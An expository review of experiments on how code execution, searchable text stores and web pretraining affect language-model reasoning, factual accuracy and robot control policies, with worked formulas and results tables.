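The best-known argument about testing models without tools began in June 2025, when a group at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The study tested reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made harder step by step. The models could not run code during the tests.

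In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves: 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers must change places. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked them.

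On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. As the reasoning models approached that point, they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not learned to reason in a way that generalizes to harder problems.

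Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the study had mistaken a limit on output length for a failure of reasoning. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks would take some 330,000 tokens, far more than the limit of 64,000. Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the study had marked models wrong for not solving those puzzles. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

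In a revised version of the study, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. The main results did not depend on either. The complete solution to the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi fits easily within the output limit, but the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen accepts that the failures begin well below the limit, but suggests that models choose to stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. Stopping early would explain an incomplete list of moves better than it would explain a wrong move.

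A more likely explanation is that small errors add up. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for only the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle and varied the number of moves. Accuracy fell as that number grew, matching a simple formula for accumulating random errors. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate per move must also have risen with the size of the puzzle. It solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, whereas a model making one error per hundred moves would complete it only about 73% of the time. With ten disks, Claude typically went wrong within the first hundred moves.

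River Crossing is the hardest case for Lawsen's argument. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and made its first mistake at about the fourth. Neither the token limit nor a slow accumulation of errors can explain that. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

The two sides also disagree about what solving a puzzle with a tool would prove. Lawsen thinks a model that can write the program understands the puzzle, and that listing thousands of moves is mechanical. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding it. They compare using a tool to a student asking for software in an integration exam, when the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the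 method. In their view, tools make a system more useful and raise its scores without improving its reasoning.

Both points have some force. Writing the Tower of Hanoi program is weak evidence of reasoning, because the program is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks. Many people who understand the puzzle would make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves, so a model's failure to complete them correctly is also weak evidence that it cannot reason.

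Shojaee and colleagues also question whether a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. Experiments with newer models provide an answer. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Sol 5.6 on randomly generated problems that the models are very unlikely to have seen in training.

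Each problem is a hidden formula made of many terms. Each term has its own switch and three bits chosen from 12, and it is on when all four are on. The formula's output is 1 if an odd number of terms are on, and 0 otherwise. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 examples of inputs and outputs, and has to name the three bits in the next term. To do this, it must work out which known terms are on in each example, correct the output for them, and find the three bits that fit the corrected outputs. With 255 known terms, this takes more than 8,000 small checks. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

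| Known terms | Model | Text only | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Sol 5.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 15 | Opus 4.8 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | Sol 5.6 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| 127 | Opus 4.8 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | Sol 5.6 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 |
| 255 | Opus 4.8 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

The collapse that Shojaee and colleagues described therefore still occurs in models from 2026, at least on this task. But a model that fails almost completely in text can write a correct program for the same problem, so writing code evidently doesn't require reliable execution. Newer models can probably go further on Apple's puzzles than those of 2025. GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 steps when computing a running sum. If it were as accurate on Tower of Hanoi moves, it would solve ten disks about 90% of the time and 15 disks about 4% of the time.

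Koplow and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came from running the program or just writing it. They let two smaller Qwen3 models solve one step with code and left the working program and its output in the models' input. Then they disabled execution and asked for the next step. The models could not carry out the program's method themselves. Their accuracy fell to the level of guessing, and three chances to revise the answer did not help.

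The method is simple to program because a computer can instantly try all 220 combinations against the 32 examples. The experiment shows that models can apply a familiar technique to an unfamiliar problem, which is more than reciting a textbook solution but less than inventing an algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues accept that tools become valuable when no one has written the program yet and a model has to reason its way to one. Systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve were built for this kind of problem.

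## Experiments that add a searchable store of text

Unlike a code interpreter, which mainly helps a model calculate, a searchable store of text mainly helps it with facts. The storage proofs imply that a small model with a store could answer as many factual questions as a much larger model without one. Experiments since 2019 largely confirm this for questions about a single fact. The gains are less consistent on questions that require reasoning, and a model with a store can still pick the wrong passage or misread the right one.

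### From a question to an answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its usual name, RAG. The system it describes works in four steps.

1. Software splits Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network converts every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and the software stores these vectors in an index.
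2. A second network converts the question into a vector of the same length.
3. The software looks for the passages whose vectors best match the question's. It scores a match by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If the question is (0.9, 0.2), a passage at (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.74 and one at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.27. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers.
4. The language model receives the question together with the best passages, typically five or ten, and writes an answer.

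Many later systems put all the passages into the model's input at once. Lewis and colleagues instead had the model consider each passage separately and then combined the results:

P(answer) = Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage).

Suppose the search gives one passage a weight of 0.6 and another a weight of 0.4. If the model assigns an answer a probability of 0.9 given the first passage and 0.2 given the second, the combined probability is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.62.

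RAG got 44.5% of answers exactly right on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with short answers. The best version of T5, which had no text store, scored 36.6%. It had 11 billion parameters, while the part of RAG that writes the answers had only 400 million. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, RAG still answered 11.8% of those questions correctly, using clues in the passages or knowledge in its weights.

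### Looking up the next word

A store can also help a model predict each next word. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained language model over a collection of text. For every position in the text, they stored a vector for the preceding words, along with the word that came next. To make a new prediction, their system, kNN-LM, finds the 1,024 stored vectors nearest to the current one. Each is a vote for the word that followed it, and nearer vectors count for more. The system then mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

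p = λ · p_store + (1 − λ) · p_model.

If λ is 0.25, the store gives the correct word a probability of 0.70 and the model gives it 0.10, then

p = 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.175 + 0.075 = 0.25.

The lookup makes the correct word two and a half times as likely. If no neighbor supports the correct word, its probability falls only from 0.10 to 0.075. The best value for the lookup's weight, λ, was 0.25 on Wikipedia text and 0.65 when the store held a kind of text that the model had not trained on.

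Khandelwal and colleagues measured the benefit by perplexity, for which lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 16 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59. Training the same model on 3 billion tokens lowered this to 15.17. Keeping the training set at 100 million tokens and putting the 3 billion in a searchable store lowered it further, to 13.73, so looking up the text worked better than training on it.

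In another test, perplexity still fell from 18.65 to 16.12 when the store held only the model's own training text, so the gain cannot have come from new information. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of the benefit without retrieval, by combining two of the model's internal representations of the text. Much of the store's apparent effect therefore came from a change in how the system made its predictions.

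### Small models with large stores

The next systems trained the model to use retrieved passages. *REALM* (2020) hid names and dates in sentences and trained a model to fill them in with the help of Wikipedia. Training also improved the search by raising the score of any passage that made the hidden words easier to predict. With 330 million parameters, REALM scored 40.4% on Natural Questions, compared with 34.5% for the standard 11-billion-parameter T5.

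Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, used a far larger store, of 1.75 trillion tokens. Their model, RETRO, had 7.5 billion parameters and retrieved text again for every 64 tokens it processed. Because RETRO indexed whole chunks, Wikipedia took 215 gigabytes, whereas kNN-LM, with a vector for every token, would have needed 15 terabytes.

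Borgeaud and colleagues report that RETRO performed comparably to GPT-3 on the Pile, a varied collection of text, with 25 times fewer parameters. The comparison is indirect, because they tested RETRO against two other large models, Jurassic-1 and Gopher, which had beaten GPT-3 on almost every part of the collection. RETRO did better than both on most parts. It did no better than an ordinary model of its own size on mathematics problems and on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, probably because the retrieved text was not useful there.

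A store this large may also contain the text used to test the model. On one set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from about 23 to 19 with a store made from Wikipedia, and to 3.9 with the full store. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute part of the drop to 3.9 to test passages that their filters had failed to remove from the store. They also tested RETRO on articles written or heavily edited after the store was complete, and it still beat the ordinary models at every size.

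Atlas, a system with 11 billion parameters and a searchable store of text, outscored Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, on Natural Questions (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). Atlas answered 42.4% of the questions correctly after its weights were trained on 64 examples, while PaLM answered 39.6% with the examples only in its input, so the store was not the only difference between the two systems.

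Comparisons between models of similar size, with and without a store, give a better idea of what the store contributes.

| System | Test | Without store | With store |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | Judging whether Wikipedia supports a claim | 64.0% | 72.5% |
| RETRO, 7 billion parameters | Natural Questions | 30.4% | 45.5% |
| Atlas, 3 billion parameters | Natural Questions, 64 examples | 6.5% | 45.0% |
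| Atlas, 11 billion parameters | MMLU, 5 examples per subject | 36.1% | 43.4% |

The smaller Atlas's large gain depended on training as well as on the store. When Izacard and colleagues attached the store to a model they had not trained to use retrieved passages, the model scored only 9.0%.

MMLU, the last test in the table, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. On this test, a store was a poor substitute for a larger model. A more careful scoring method raised Atlas's result to 47.9%, but Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and no store, scored 67.5%.

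Two years later, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) found the same division in models that had no special training in retrieval. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, they added three retrieved passages to the models' input. On Natural Questions and another trivia test, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and a store of under 100 billion tokens beat the 13-billion-parameter version without a store. On MMLU, a larger store helped models of every size, but the smaller model never overtook the larger. On medical exam questions, only the weakest model clearly benefited. Shao and colleagues suspect that these exams depend more on reasoning, and that their store held too little relevant material.

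### How the gain changes with scale

If training keeps putting more knowledge into a model's weights, the model might eventually not need a store of text. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then gave each model stores of different sizes and tested it on nine sets of questions.

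In Singh and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit came from a fairly small store. With one token of stored text per parameter, models typically achieved 91% of the largest gain observed. A model with a billion parameters would therefore get most of the gain from a store of a billion tokens, and little more from one 20 times larger. Shao and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign of a limit. Their store was about 70 times as large as Singh and colleagues' largest, and it included specialized sources such as scientific papers. A larger store probably keeps helping when it adds the specific documents needed to answer a question.

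Whether small or large models gain more from retrieval depends on the measure. In Singh and colleagues' study, retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more in small models with little training, but it raised multiple-choice accuracy more in larger, better-trained models. An invented example shows how both can be true. A passage raises a small model's probability for the correct option from 1% to 4%, while a wrong option stays at 6%. The probability has quadrupled, but the model still answers incorrectly. In a larger model, the passage raises the correct option from 30% to 36%, above a wrong option at 33%. The relative increase is much smaller, but the model now answers correctly.

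Borgeaud and colleagues found that the benefit stayed constant as models grew from 150 million to 7 billion parameters, but Singh and colleagues found that it had largely leveled off at 3 billion by one measure, the improvement in perplexity per stored token. Borgeaud and colleagues' model, RETRO, learned to use retrieved text throughout its training and had a much larger store. Its tests also measured how well it predicted whole documents, and a model can score better on this by copying from similar documents. Neither study tested models as large as those of 2026.

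Singh and colleagues also compared stores of new text with stores of text the model had already trained on. In models of 728 million parameters or more, the familiar text provided 72–92% of the benefit of the new text. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often cannot recall facts stored in their weights. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) found a similar effect in Llama 3.1, using a store that probably overlapped heavily with the model's training data. Retrieval improved the MMLU score about as much as using 3.56 times the training computation would have.

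### What current models know without search

Today's leading models contain far more knowledge than those in the early experiments. The firm Artificial Analysis tests them on difficult factual questions without search or other tools. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. One question is about the heating value of a type of coal coke, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, and an answer of 25 counts as partially correct. The firm instructs models to answer only if they are confident.

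The test has three measures. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions it does not answer correctly, which also include those it answers partially or not at all. The *net score* is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

In the late-2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It therefore gives wrong answers to about 12 questions in 100, more than half of the 21 it doesn't answer correctly, despite the instruction to answer only when confident.

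Comparison with the first results, from November 2025, suggests that the best models have improved mainly by recalling more facts. Claude 4.1 Opus had the top net score then, 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% wrongly, so it gave wrong answers to just under half of the questions it didn't get right. In spring 2026, the top accuracy listed by Artificial Analysis was still only 57%. Claude Fable 5.2 makes far fewer errors than Claude 4.1 Opus, on a harder set of questions, but it is no more likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly.

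Other models do decline to answer when they don't know. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a hallucination rate of 4%. The rate for OpenAI's models has also fallen, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). But a model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%.

Hallucination rates from different tests can be hard to compare. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first announced a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and later changed it. The gap between 4.2% and 51% is too large to be random variation and probably reflects different questions and definitions. Artificial Analysis divides only by the questions a model misses, so a model that makes few errors overall can still have a high rate.

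AA-Omniscience tests models only with search off. Measuring how much search adds would require the same models to answer the same questions with search on, because separate search benchmarks use different questions and scoring rules. The early experiments suggest that the improvement would be large, since nearly all AA-Omniscience questions have a short answer that appears in a published source. But those experiments used much weaker models, which had more to gain.

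### Finding the passage and reading it

With search on, a model can fail because the search does not find the answer or because the model does not use what it finds. If *r* is the chance that the retrieved passages contain the answer, *s* the chance that the model answers correctly when they do, and *g* the chance that it answers correctly when they don't, then

accuracy = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *g*.

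Suppose that *r* is 90%, *s* is 95% and *g* is 20%. Accuracy is then 85.5% + 2% = 87.5%. Failed searches account for 8 of the 12.5 percentage points of error, and the other 4.5 come from questions where the model had the answer in its input. A model that scored 79% from memory would make fewer errors overall with search, but some would be new, because a misleading passage can cause the model to miss a question it would have answered correctly unaided.

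An ablation in *REALM* measured the separate contributions of its search component and its reader, the component that reads the retrieved passages. A system without REALM's training scored 31.3% on Natural Questions. Replacing only its search component with REALM's raised the score to 37.4%, replacing only its reader raised it to 35.3%, and replacing both raised it to 38.2%. The search component therefore contributed more than the reader in that system. With REALM's search component, the share of questions for which the answer was in the top five passages, measured before the final training on questions, rose from 13.9% to 38.5%.

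A mismatch between the model and its index can outweigh the benefit of training. Training changes how REALM converts text into vectors, so software must keep recomputing the index. When the index was 30 times as out of date as usual, the score dropped to 28.7%, lower than with no REALM training, even though the text in the store had not changed.

Search also requires knowledge. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model must understand the context and acronyms in a question to write a good search term. People face a similar problem. For the hardest questions in GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, Artificial Analysis cites scores of 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts who could use the web. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%.

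A model that controls its own searches must also detect when it needs one. Jackson and colleagues argue that models that are poor at predicting which questions they can answer will search needlessly and fail to search when they should. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 may never look up the questions it gets wrong if it is confident in its answers. A harness can avoid this problem by searching for every question, but this takes more time and retrieves more irrelevant text.

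Irrelevant text can lower performance. Borgeaud and colleagues' largest model improved as the number of retrieved chunks rose to 40, then got worse, while their smallest benefited from only ten. Atlas scored 45.1% on Natural Questions with a store containing only Wikipedia, and 42.4% when the store also included web pages. The web pages may have displaced better passages, but the date of the text also matters. Izacard and colleagues gained 3.6 points in a related test by using a version of Wikipedia from the same period as the questions.

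Conflicting passages are a problem because standard retrieval ranks text by relevance without checking whether it is true. Suppose one passage gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened and another gives 1932. In Lewis and colleagues' formula, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would favor 1931 even if that date came from an unreliable blog and 1932 came from the city's archive. If several websites had copied the blog, they could fill all five places in the search results and exclude the archive. A current model that receives all the passages together can compare their sources, but only if the search has found the reliable one.

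### Facts that must be combined or counted

Some answers require more than one passage. When Lewis and colleagues asked RAG to write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, it relied on one passage for *The Sun Also Rises* and another for *A Farewell to Arms*. It depended on each passage only for the first word of the title, because the rest was in its weights. Human judges also made 452 comparisons between RAG's quiz clues and those of the same language model without a store. They found RAG's clue more factual 42.7% of the time and the other model's 7.1% of the time.

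That task was relatively easy because both passages mentioned Hemingway. With a chained question, such as where the mother of a book's author was born, the passage that gives the birthplace may not mention the book, so a single search for the original question can easily miss it. After full training, Atlas scored 50.6% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different Wikipedia articles, compared with 61.3% on Natural Questions and 84.0% on TriviaQA. The questions differ in other ways too, so the lower HotpotQA score is only weak evidence that combining facts was the difficulty.

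Current systems deal with such questions by searching repeatedly. An agent looks up the author, reads the result and uses the name in its next search. Errors add up over several searches, as in other long tasks, but an agent can reduce them by rewording a failed search or checking a second source.

DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark, tests agents on questions that take several searches and often have a list as the answer. Doroshenko reports in an April 2026 newsletter that Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent did best among 13 systems, with an F1 score of 81.9%. F1 penalizes both missing items and wrong ones. If the correct list has 20 items and an agent returns 18, of which 16 are correct, it has missed a fifth of the list but still gets an F1 score of 2 × 16 / (20 + 18), or about 84%.

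Counting is harder still for text retrieval. To answer "How many cartons did the household throw away in 2026?", a system needs every relevant record, and the five most similar passages would not be enough. If the records are in a structured database, the model can write a query in SQL, the standard database language, and leave the counting to the database:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM cartons
WHERE discarded_on BETWEEN '2026-01-01' AND '2026-12-31';
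```

The query checks every row, however many there are, but the model has to interpret the columns correctly. If the household also fills in `discarded_on` when it finishes a carton, the query will run without an error and return the wrong number.

Such unwritten conventions caused much of the difficulty in *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL* (Cook, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases from various fields. With a description of each database but no further guidance, GPT-4o got 32.9% right. A second model, which could see the correct queries, then acted as a human expert and explained GPT-4o's mistakes until GPT-4o succeeded or reached a limit. The system saved the successful queries and the lessons from these conversations in a searchable memory. When it tried the same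 questions again with this memory, it got 81.7% right.

The gain shows that the system could find and reuse what it had stored, but it doesn't measure skill on new questions, because the memory already held correct queries for most of the test questions. Cook and colleagues also tested a simpler version that always retrieved the memories most similar to the question. It scored 77.4% when the memory held only questions and their queries, and 64.5% when they added the written lessons. The lessons helped only in the version that let the model choose its own search terms and work through the problem in steps.

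## Experiments on robot policies built from web-trained models

To measure what web training adds to a vision-language-action model (VLA), researchers train versions of the policy with and without web material and compare the results. They can't disconnect the web knowledge, as they can with a text store, because it is held in the same weights that control the robot. In most of these comparisons, web training helps a robot recognize objects and follow instructions but does much less for its movement.

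### How a vision-language model learns to move a robot

Each of RT-2's movements is described by eight numbers. Brohan and colleagues had a vision-language model produce these numbers by assigning each possible value to a token the model already had. One of their starting models, PaLI-X, had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so they used those. For the other, PaLM-E, they reassigned the 256 least-used tokens.

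They then turned recorded demonstrations into questions about camera images, with answers such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". Between a third and a half of the training examples were still ordinary web material, such as captions and questions about photographs. When the robot is running, software restricts the model to tokens that represent movements.

Tokens are poorly suited to fast, precise control. π0.5, a later VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, controls at least 18 quantities 50 times a second. At one token per value, a second of movement would take at least 900 tokens. Compression reduces that number, but Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that a model with compressed tokens still needed about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement.

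Many newer VLAs therefore have an action module, a smaller network that reads the vision-language model's internal representations and produces movements as continuous numbers. A common training method is flow matching. Software mixes a demonstrated movement *a* with random noise ω,

mixture = τ*a* + (1 − τ)ω,

where τ is between 0 and 1, and the module learns to predict the difference ω − *a*. To produce a new movement, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted difference in small steps. Suppose the right movement is 4 centimeters and the random starting value is 10. The difference is 6, so ten steps of 0.6 bring the value down to 4. A real module does this for every joint at once, over a short stretch of future movement. Driess and colleagues give a control rate of 10 times a second for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and 1.3 for VLAs that output tokens.

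### RT-2 and unfamiliar objects

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials to find out what RT-2 gained from training on web data. They compared it with RT-1, a policy of 35 million parameters that learned from the same robot demonstrations but did not start from a vision-language model. They also tested MOO, in which a separate vision-language model only marks the target object in the camera image. The last column of the table covers instructions that require knowledge absent from the robot data, such as moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift or a banana to "the sum of two plus one".

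| Policy | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and places | Instructions that need web knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 92% | 32% | 17% |
| MOO | 75% | 35% | not tested |
| RT-2, 12 billion parameters | 93% | 62% | 40% |
| RT-2, 55 billion parameters | 91% | 62% | 60% |

RT-2 was no better than RT-1 at familiar tasks, so its advantage was in applying known movements to new things. The comparison with MOO suggests that training one model both to recognize objects and to control the robot can work better than using a separate model to identify the object. One caution is that the 12-billion-parameter version started from a model already trained on images from robots, some similar to the test scenes, though not on the movements that went with them.

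RT-1 is also far smaller than RT-2, so Brohan and colleagues ran an ablation on the PaLI-X version. A five-billion-parameter model with no web pretraining succeeded in 9% of the unfamiliar tests. Starting from the web-trained weights raised this to 42%, and including web material during robot training raised it to 44%. Including web material helped the 55-billion-parameter model more, raising its success rate from 52% to about 62%.

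The jump from 9% to 42% probably overstates the benefit of web pretraining. RT-1 reached 32% with no vision-language pretraining, which suggests that there were too few demonstrations to train a five-billion-parameter network from scratch. The smaller RT-2 scored 12 percentage points higher than RT-1. Keeping web data in the training mix had mixed effects at that size. Success rose from 24% to 60% with the easier unfamiliar objects but fell from 50% to 29% with the harder unfamiliar backgrounds.

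RT-2 was limited to the kinds of movement in its demonstrations, and it did poorly at grasping objects by the handle, folding towels and wiping with them. In a pushing test with unfamiliar objects, a smaller version correctly moved to a pen, but the pen rolled off the table.

### π0.5 and unfamiliar homes

Most of RT-2's tasks involved picking up or moving a single object. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a VLA could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. The researchers recorded about 400 hours of demonstrations by two-armed robots on wheels in roughly 100 homes. These recordings provided only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, laboratory tasks, web images and examples of how to divide a chore into steps.

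π0.5 learned movements as tokens in this first stage, and Black and colleagues added an action module in the second. At run time, the model first writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the plate". The action module then produces the movement from that text and the camera images. In three unfamiliar homes, the robots put dishes in sinks, items in drawers and clothes in laundry baskets, in tasks that took about two to five minutes each.

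Black and colleagues tested how much variety the training needed by changing the number of homes and other locations in the mobile-robot data from 3 to 104. In mock homes built for testing, performance generally rose with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as a control version trained in the test homes. A version trained on the same 104 locations but without the other data sources did much worse.

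In ablations, removing data from other robots lowered performance substantially. Removing web data made no statistically significant difference to performance on household chores, but it made the robot much worse at picking out a named object of a type absent from the robot data. As with RT-2, web data helped more with identifying unfamiliar objects than with routine tasks such as putting a cup in a sink.

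Every version of π0.5 started as a web-trained vision-language model, so Black and colleagues measured only the value of continuing that training. Their experiment does not show that a robot can do chores equally well without any web training. With ten trials per task, they could also have missed a small effect.

π0.7, the successor to π0.5, has a similar design. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it joins Google's Gemma3, a language model with four billion parameters, to an action module with 860 million. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model matches specialist models on a wide range of dexterous tasks and shows the first signs of recombining skills. In one experiment, it folded laundry with a new robot for which the company had no laundry demonstrations. The model had to apply a skill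 learned on one body to another, which goes further than recognizing a new object. The company attributes the improvement mainly to the training method, not the architecture.

### Better models do not always make better policies

If web knowledge helps a robot, a more capable vision-language model might make a better policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLM4VLA* by converting nine vision-language models into vision-language-action models (VLAs) in the same way. Each model received one camera image and an instruction, and an added network with less than 1% of the total parameters converted its output into movements. The group left out readings of the arm's position so that the policies could not learn their movements from them.

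All the tests took place in simulation. In Calvin, a policy learns in three versions of a tabletop scene and attempts 1,000 sequences of five tasks in a fourth version with different colors. The score is the average number of tasks completed per sequence. In SimplerEnv, a policy learns from recordings of real robots and attempts four simulated tasks 24 times each. Libero-Long has ten longer tasks, with 50 attempts at each.

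Pretraining made a large difference. The table compares policies that started from pretrained weights with policies of the same design that started from random weights.

| Starting model | Calvin, pretrained | Calvin, from scratch | SimplerEnv, pretrained | SimplerEnv, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 3.86 | 1.38 | 48.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 4.06 | 1.77 | 46.8% | 18.2% |
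| PaliGemma 1 | 3.51 | 1.13 | 55.3% | 14.5% |

As with RT-2, some of the gap may arise because networks this large need more data than the robot recordings provide. The comparison also doesn't distinguish between what the models learned from images and what they learned from language.

Among the pretrained models, general ability was a poor guide to success.

| Starting model | Parameters | Calvin | SimplerEnv | Libero-Long |
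|---|---|---|---|---|
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.0 billion | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' scores on general tests of vision and language and their scores on robot tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation and 0 none. It was 0.84 for Calvin, −0.36 for SimplerEnv and −0.19 for Libero-Long. With so few models, the two negative values are too close to zero to show that weaker models make better policies. The Calvin result mostly reflects a difference between the Qwen family and the others, since the smallest Qwen3-VL model did best. The general scores are also approximate, because the group used many benchmarks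 for Qwen but a few specialized ones for PaliGemma and KosMos-2, and scaled those scores down to compensate.

The most striking comparison, between KosMos-2 and a model with 18 times as many parameters, also rests on few trials. Nearly half of KosMos-2's 15.6-point lead in SimplerEnv comes from one task, stacking cubes, where it succeeded in 7 of 24 trials and the larger model in none. The larger model is also a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a generally stronger model will reliably make a better robot policy.

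Training on skills closer to robotics did not help either. After training on 1.4 million examples of pointing at locations in images, Qwen2.5-VL 3B became about 20% better at pointing. But the policy built from it completed an average of 3.78 tasks per Calvin sequence, slightly fewer than the 3.86 completed by the policy built from the original model. Zhang and colleagues tried seven kinds of extra training, including questions about distances and robot actions, and none raised the Calvin score.

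Next, they froze individual parts of three models, keeping those weights fixed while the rest learned to control the robot. Freezing the vision encoder, which converts images into vectors, lowered SimplerEnv success by 21 to 42 percentage points. Freezing the word embeddings, the table that gives each text token its starting vector, changed it by −3 to +2 points. The group concludes that vision, not language, is the main bottleneck. But the language model's layers after the embeddings kept learning in both conditions, so the experiment does not show how much those layers matter.

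A follow-up experiment suggests why the encoder has to change. An encoder trained on captions may represent that a spoon is next to a cup without representing the spoon's exact angle, which a gripper needs. Zhang and colleagues first taught Qwen3-VL 4B to predict movements from images of real robots, then froze its encoder and trained the model as a policy. The model scored 45.7% if the encoder had been free to change in the first stage, 28.0% if it had not, and 27.6% without that stage. Because the images were real, the encoder must have needed more than an adjustment to simulated graphics.

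### How robot training erodes language ability

Building a VLA requires changing a vision-language model so that it can control a robot, but the changes can damage the knowledge that made the model worth using. In an example from Driess and colleagues, a robot running the policy π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of trash instead.

They trace the problem to the action module, which starts with random weights and therefore makes large errors early in training. The resulting gradients, which specify how to change each weight to reduce the error, pass back into the vision-language model and disturb weights that already worked. Freezing the vision-language model would protect it, but policies trained that way had a success rate of 0% because the original representations lacked information that control requires.

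The solution that Driess and colleagues propose is called knowledge insulation. The vision-language model learns to predict movements as tokens, and it continues to train on web images and text. At the same time, the action module learns to produce continuous movements from the model's representations. The total error is

token error + α × movement error,

where α sets the weight of the second part. Software blocks the gradients of the movement error from reaching the vision-language model, so they change only the action module. The robot uses only this module's movements at run time, which keeps control fast. Driess and colleagues found that insulation sped up training and improved generalization.

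Even with insulation, a policy can learn to ignore its instructions. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a demonstration may contain hundreds of images and movements but only one instruction. If every recording from a certain kitchen shows a robot picking up a cup, a policy can learn to pick up the cup whenever it sees that kitchen, regardless of the instruction.

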